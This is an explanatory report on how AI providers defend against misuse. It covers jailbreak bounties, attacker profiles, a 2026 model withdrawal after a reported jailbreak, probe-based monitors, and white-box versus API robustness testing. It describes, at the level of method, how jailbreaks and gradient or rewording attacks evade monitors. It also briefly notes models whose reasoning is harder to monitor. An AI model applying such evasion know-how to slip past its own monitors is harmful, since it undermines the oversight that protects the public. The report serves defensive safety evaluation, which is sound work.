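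The bigger obstacle may be learning that the jailbreak exists. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading companies with concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both run bounties for jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction, open only to selected participants who sign non-disclosure agreements. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced detailed instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

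The agreements may also stop a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company from warning others whose models it works on. Those models would then stay exposed after the first company patches its own. Anthropic has since opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that anyone can use without signing an agreement, and it explicitly allows people to tell other affected companies. The programme doesn't pay for reports, and it doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

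### Who the attackers are

Companies' threat reports describe only the attackers those companies caught, so they probably understate attackers' skill. The reports do show how much attackers vary.

Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* summarises Anthropic's September report on misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance, propaganda, fraud and weapons development. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* adds that the report names the hacking group ShinyHunters and describes another group whose work resembles that of the Russia-based Midnight Blizzard. The second group allegedly used AI to build software that automatically rewrote its malware whenever security products detected it. People who can automate this could presumably also automate attacks on a model's safeguards.

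Lack of hacking skill is becoming less of a barrier to attackers. Anthropic writes in the report that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", since models can supply the labour and tools that once set state-backed groups apart. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, a Nigerian terrorist group, teaches its members jailbreaking so they can get help with weapons and planning attacks.

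The people in the biological cases had a different kind of skill, as Anthropic describes them as working scientists. Over 30 days, it found about 35 research efforts that might be of concern, but couldn't be sure whether any of those people meant harm. One user asked for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape the immune system. Such work could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. Anthropic blocked the request, and grew more suspicious because the application named a military research institute as the site of the work.

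If a vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher send the same text, the monitor has to give both the same score, so improving the probe can't fully solve this kind of case. To tell the two apart, the provider needs information from outside the exchange, such as who the customer is, where they work and what else they have asked. In the bounty tests, by contrast, the classifier was supposed to block every target question.

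Capital FM also reports a less subtle case from Google, in which someone tried to get Gemini to provide a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents. A monitor can easily detect such a request if the person states it plainly.

Attackers can also choose models with weaker safeguards. Only one case in Anthropic's report, a large, covert campaign to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. The users in the other cases chose Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic put lighter biological safeguards on older models such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it judged that they couldn't give a skilled person meaningful help.

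The pattern might mean that the stronger safeguards drove attackers away. It might also reflect how recent the newer models were, since Fable 5 was available for less than three months of the period. Or Anthropic may have missed some misuse of Fable. If attackers did move to older models, the stricter monitor still limited them to less capable help. The size of that benefit depends on how much more capable the protected model is than the best alternative, which for hacking may now be an open-weight model with no monitor.

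### The June 2026 withdrawal

On Friday 12 June 2026, days after the launch of Anthropic's Fable 5, a single reported jailbreak led the US Commerce Department to use export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, reported that the company disabled both models that night. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A provider that can't verify a customer's nationality will also struggle to recognise a banned customer who returns under a new name.

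Accounts of the jailbreak differ. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* says Amazon researchers found it in Fable 5. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, says Amazon told the administration about a way to access Mythos 5 that threatened national security, which raised concern in the White House about China's access to the model. Fable is the same kind of model as Mythos with more safeguards, so both accounts could describe the same finding.

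Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes how serious the jailbreak was. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws, which the company says other public models could find without a jailbreak. In the weeks before launch, it had also tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations. SecurityWeek reports that an external bounty programme with over 1,000 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak either.

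Anthropic disputed the standard for a recall as much as the facts. It said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find universal ones eventually. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to find, keep the others narrow, and detect and stop successful attacks quickly. If one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, it said, no company could release a frontier model. But the government had to consider what a foreign state might do with a jailbreak method before anyone fixed it, and a state can pay for even a very expensive search for one.

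The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both "extraordinarily strong". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

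The new classifier was ready within 18 days, under extreme pressure. A 99% block rate on a known technique is good, but someone who can make hundreds of attempts could well get through, so the patch still depends on account enforcement.

Anthropic has since published a scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A shared scale could make it easier to agree whether to respond to a narrow jailbreak by withdrawing the model or by patching a classifier.

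### Production monitors in December 2026

Anthropic doesn't consider its current filters good enough for its next models. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the pause will last until Anthropic is better at flagging misuse. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security around the model's weights. Amodei said no safety or security incident prompted the training delay.

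Better flagging could mean fewer missed attacks, fewer false alarms or both. Each missed attack is more dangerous when the model is more capable, so a miss rate that was acceptable for Claude Sonnet 4.5 might not be acceptable for its successors. Stricter thresholds would reduce misses, but users have already complained about Fable's thresholds.

Anthropic has also begun to use more elaborate tools for reading activations, including some that translate them into text. Lindsey wrote on 3 December that some of the company's production monitors are based on these tools, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These monitors look mainly for misaligned behaviour by the model itself. The need for them is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more problems without writing down its reasoning than earlier Claude models did, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6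 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The probe in the January study has the simpler task of producing a single score for one kind of misuse. Anthropic uses it to select which exchanges get a closer look from a second classifier, which corrects the false alarms that make up most of the probe's escalations. For the 94.5% of traffic that the probe doesn't escalate, its decision stands unless a later check finds a problem.

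## Which access should a robustness test assume?

Volunteers who attacked the probe-based system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 through an API found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Bailey and colleagues, who had the weights of both the model and the monitor, cut the detection rate of some research probes to zero. These results would lead a provider to nearly opposite conclusions about whether probes are worth using. Researchers disagree about which kind of test should count for more.

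### The case for giving the attacker everything

One argument for white-box testing starts from Kerckhoffs's principle that only the key should have to stay secret. Armies lose equipment and manuals to the enemy, and replacing a whole cipher system takes much longer than replacing a key. Kerckhoffs also required that users be able to change the key at will.

If an attacker steals the weights of a model and its probe, the provider can't easily replace either one. Retraining an ordinary probe on similar data does little to stop old evasions, and changing the model's weights means training another model. This is a reason to test on the assumption that the attacker has both sets of weights.

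Under the principle, though, the defender still keeps the key secret, and any cipher would fail a test in which the attacker had it. For a monitor with a real key, such as activation watermarking, the equivalent test is to give the attacker the design and the base model but not the key, as Aremu and colleagues did.

Another argument for white-box testing is that it gets closer to the worst case. Someone with the weights can do everything an API user can do, so a monitor that withstands the best white-box attack also withstands the best black-box attack. An API test shows only what one group managed in a limited time, and later groups may do better. An automated attacker built by Anthropic has already overtaken Anthropic's bounty participants, and in February 2026 AISI announced another automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

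The best objection to white-box tests is that few real attackers have full access and still need to evade the monitor, since someone who steals a model can run it without the monitor. The main exceptions are insiders at a company that monitors their use of the model, and people who study one model's weights to attack a related model behind an API. For other attackers, a white-box test stands in for future methods, and nobody knows how close those methods will come to what gradient-based attacks achieve today.

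### The case for testing through the API

An API test measures the risk a provider faces from its customers. It covers the whole service, including the model's refusals, the text classifier behind the probe, and any account bans the provider leaves on. A white-box test of the probe alone could lead a provider to drop a monitor that takes almost no compute and stops most misuse.

API tests can also distinguish between systems that all eventually fail, if they measure how long a jailbreak takes to find and not only whether one exists. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that AISI had found jailbreaks for every frontier model it tested, but that the time needed varied widely. For some models, it rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content.

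Those who prefer white-box tests can reply that a figure of seven hours depends on the testers as much as on the system. If someone finds a better method, the figure could fall to ten minutes even if the monitor stays the same. An API test can also make a weak monitor look strong, because the model may refuse requests that the monitor would have missed. If a later update makes the model more compliant, those attacks may succeed.

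A black-box test is more informative when the monitor fails, and a white-box test when it passes, because those results are less expected. If a monitor fails against ordinary users with a few hours to spare, the provider has a problem whatever the white-box results. If it withstands capable attackers with full access, the provider can worry much less about leaks. A white-box failure or a black-box pass is harder to interpret, and most published results are one or the other. For deciding whether to release a model through an API, a black-box test of the whole service seems the better primary evidence, as long as the provider repeats it with new attackers and methods. A white-box test of the monitor is more useful for finding weaknesses and for judging how much harm a leak would do.

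### Why a failed gradient attack proves little

Passing a white-box test is reassuring only if the attack was strong. Researchers found that many defences for image classifiers had seemed robust just because they made the gradient useless to attackers.

Suppose a defence rounds the brightness of each pixel to the nearest ten before classifying the image. A pixel with a brightness of 123 becomes 120. Raising it to 123.01 still gives 120, so the gradient is zero, and a gradient-based attack can't use it to choose how to change the pixel. But raising the brightness to 126 gives 130, which can change the classification. An attacker who tries a few brightness values at random would quickly discover this.

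In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences published at a leading conference with claims of white-box robustness. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise misleading. When the team adapted its attacks to account for this, six of the seven defences failed completely and the other partly.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) turns this experience into checks for testers. A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box one, since the attacker has more information. If it does worse, the white-box attack is probably broken. Attacks should also succeed more often when the tester allows larger changes to the image, and should nearly always succeed when the changes are unlimited. The paper also recommends trying gradient-free attacks and random noise.

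Defences kept failing despite these checks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen more defences, whose designers had generally tried to test them against attackers who adapt. In 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported similar results for language models. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences it tested, although the original evaluations of most of the twelve had found success rates near zero.

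Probes can have uninformative gradients too, because σ is almost flat when its input is large. If w·x + b is 12, the slope of the score is about 0.000006, which low-precision arithmetic may round to zero even though w·x + b still varies with the text. A probe that takes the maximum over windows has a gradient that reflects only the highest-scoring window. If gradient attacks do worse against this design than against a probe that averages over windows, the design may be more robust, or the attacks may be less well suited to it.

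Ehghaghi and colleagues' results on small models without monitors would fail the first of Carlini's checks, because their gradient-based attack succeeded on fewer requests than an attack that used a language model to rewrite prompts. A developer who tried only the gradient-based attack would have thought the models were safer than they were.

### A comparison that varies only access

To isolate the effect of access, researchers would have to give several groups of testers the same model, monitor, harmful requests, false positive rate and compute budget, and vary only the testers' access.

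| Condition | Access to the model | Access to the monitor | Quantity to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Prompts and answers | None | Evasion rate |
| B | Prompts and answers | Verdict on each attempt | Evasion rate, and gain over A (the value of visible blocks) |
| C | Prompts and answers | Score for each attempt | Evasion rate, and gain over B (the value of scores) |
| D | Weights | Verdict on each attempt | Evasion rate, and gain over B (the value of the model's weights) |
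| E | Weights | Weights | Evasion rate, and gain over D (the value of the monitor's weights) |

The evasion rate is the share of requests on which testers succeed. The same judge should apply the same standard of harm in all five conditions.

Researchers should report the success rate at many levels of computation, because the gap between conditions depends on how much computation testers use. Suppose testers with all the weights succeed on half of the requests after 10 units of computation, while testers with only prompts and verdicts need 1,000 units to do the same. The gap in success rates might be 40 percentage points at 10 units but disappear by 100,000 units, when both groups might have reached 95%. The hundredfold difference in computation would describe the value of access better than either gap, because it distinguishes how hard an evasion is to find from whether one exists.

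Testers in every condition should be free to use any method their access permits. If the white-box group had to rely on gradients, the comparison would measure the quality of that one method, and more access could seem to make attackers worse. All groups should get the same budget for developing their methods, and they should develop them on requests that don't appear in the final test. Researchers can measure the budget by counting computation as Ehghaghi and colleagues did. Human time is harder to convert into computation, so the cleanest comparison would use only automated attackers.

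Researchers can detect a difference between evasion rates of 40% and 50% with a manageable number of requests. At the usual 5% significance level, they need about 385 requests per condition for an 80% chance of detecting it, if each condition gets different requests. Using the same requests in every condition reduces this number, to about 155 if two conditions' results differ on only a fifth of the requests.

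Researchers should turn off account bans during the main comparison but record every flag to estimate the effect of bans afterwards. Academic researchers could run all five conditions on an open-weight model. For a closed model, only the developer, or outsiders it trusts with the weights, could run conditions D and E.

Existing studies differ in too many ways to replace a direct comparison of access levels. For example, Google's rewording test allowed one attempt per request, while Anthropic's bounty participants spent many hours looking for methods that work on most questions. Comparing either with Bailey and colleagues' full-access results would not isolate the effect of access, because the model, goal, budget and definition of success also differ.

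Differences between models are probably a large confound when comparing white-box and black-box results. White-box studies mostly use open-weight models, because outsiders can't get the weights of closed ones. According to Davies, open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. Matching models by capability wouldn't remove the confound, because capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

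Aremu and colleagues came closest to a matched comparison for one kind of access. On one model and at a fixed false positive rate, letting the attacker practise on a substitute raised their ordinary probe's miss rate by 18 percentage points. But that gap comes from a single attack family and doesn't show how much access to gradients or the model's weights would help an attacker.

### How current standards treat access and effort

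The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. It covers jailbreaks for cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes its four scores, each from 0 to 3:

- capability gain, or how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do,
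- capability scope, or how many kinds of attack it works for,
- ease of deployment, or how little skill and human effort it takes to use,
- ease of discovery, or how easily an attacker could find it.

Access matters mainly because it affects how easily a jailbreak can be discovered. A jailbreak scores 0 if finding it takes very heavy spending, elevated access or special infrastructure, and 3 if anyone can look it up. An evasion that requires privileged access therefore gets the same score as one that any customer could find at great expense. Limiting privileges helps a provider with the first kind, but the second becomes cheaper to find as computing gets cheaper.

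A prompt that testers find with privileged access might also work for ordinary users. It would score 0 for discovery while it stayed secret and 3 once someone published it, even if the monitor didn't change. The score is a reasonable guide to how urgently a company should fix a known jailbreak, but it doesn't measure how robust the monitor is.

Anthropic's earlier draft scale treats discovery in a similar way. A technique scores 0 for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A separate score, "ease of weaponization", measures how easy the technique is to use once the attacker knows it. If the capability gain is zero, the other scores don't count. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. This would have been severe then but rates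 zero today, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

The Forum advises against relying on its provisional draft yet. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test the first version on different jailbreaks and take comments until 21 December.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies publish how easily attackers can bypass their safeguards, how well the model performs when they do, and the false positive rate on harmless prompts. Companies would report these for each major deployment, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. For example, Anthropic's biological classifiers didn't run on contractors' platforms for 11 months, a gap that a single figure per model would miss.

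GovAI also outlines "safeguard levels" for judging whether a deployment is secure enough against particular kinds of attacker. This seems better than assuming the same level of access in every test, because a monitor could be adequate against a novice with an API key but not against a state that has stolen an earlier model. But GovAI notes that today's evaluations mostly cover safeguards in the model rather than the whole system, which also includes access controls and monitoring after release.

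The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, similarly recommends that developers begin by stating what their safeguards must prevent, which attackers they have in mind and what they assume about those attackers. Developers can then test the safeguards together or separately, and should involve third parties. The guidance excludes measures against model theft, so a developer who follows it still needs a separate argument about stolen weights.

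AISI and its collaborators later described how to turn test results into an estimate of risk. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a red team attacks the system to find its weaknesses, trying to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. For each member of the team, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent, then adjusts the curve for defences it tested separately, such as account bans.

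Suppose a tester who can't be banned takes 12 hours to fulfil one request and triggers 60 flags. If the provider closes accounts at the third flag, a real attacker would use up 20 accounts. At an hour and a half to set up each account, the attacker would need another 30 hours, or 42 in total.

The developer then puts the adjusted curve into a model of how many people would give up at each level of effort. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds that the developer should update the estimate after release, using further tests or a bounty programme. The method depends on rough guesses about how determined attackers are, but it connects a robustness test to a decision about release.

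### Why testers may need more access than attackers

Red teams are usually small and short of time. Ten testers working 40 hours each spend 400 hours on a system, but if ten thousand customers each spend one hour trying to misuse it, their total is 25 times as long. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, therefore proposes giving red teams extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences or looser thresholds that make the system easier to attack.

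Extra access also lets testers measure each defence separately. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests and its monitor misses 40% of the harmful answers it gives. In 200 attempts, testers would see about four harmful answers and one or two misses, too few to estimate the miss rate. With a version of the model that never refuses, 200 attempts would produce about 80 misses, enough to estimate the rate to within seven percentage points. Attacks that get past refusals may be harder or easier for the monitor to detect than plain requests, so testers still need to test the complete system.

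SecureBio, an organisation that evaluates biological risks from AI, asks developers to let it test model versions as close as possible to the deployed system, with safeguards on. It also requests versions without safety filters or safety training, to see what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

Developers have sometimes given government testers much more access than customers get. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave AISI access to safeguard prototypes, models without guardrails and internal monitoring models during tests of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic writes in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it let government testers see its classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks and find vulnerabilities faster.

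That speed makes it harder to estimate risk from the results. If testers who can see the monitor's scores need 40 hours to find an evasion, a customer might need 50 hours or 5,000. Replaying the successful prompt through the ordinary API shows whether it works there, but not how long a customer would take to find it. The matched comparison would estimate how much time or computation each kind of access saves. Without that estimate, a provider can treat the testers' time as a cautious lower bound only for customers who are no more skilled than the testers.

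Giving testers more access is also risky. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone who can query the safety classifiers directly could learn their weaknesses and leak or misuse that knowledge. They suggest an API that lets outsiders run particular white-box analyses without receiving the weights, along with temporary accounts, logs and confidentiality agreements. They would reserve the fullest access for models that represent a step change in capability or for decisions that depend on the test results.

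The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it in practical terms. In the UK, companies work with AISI voluntarily. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that Anthropic launched the model in September 2026 without giving AISI early access, though similar American organisations had it. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing.
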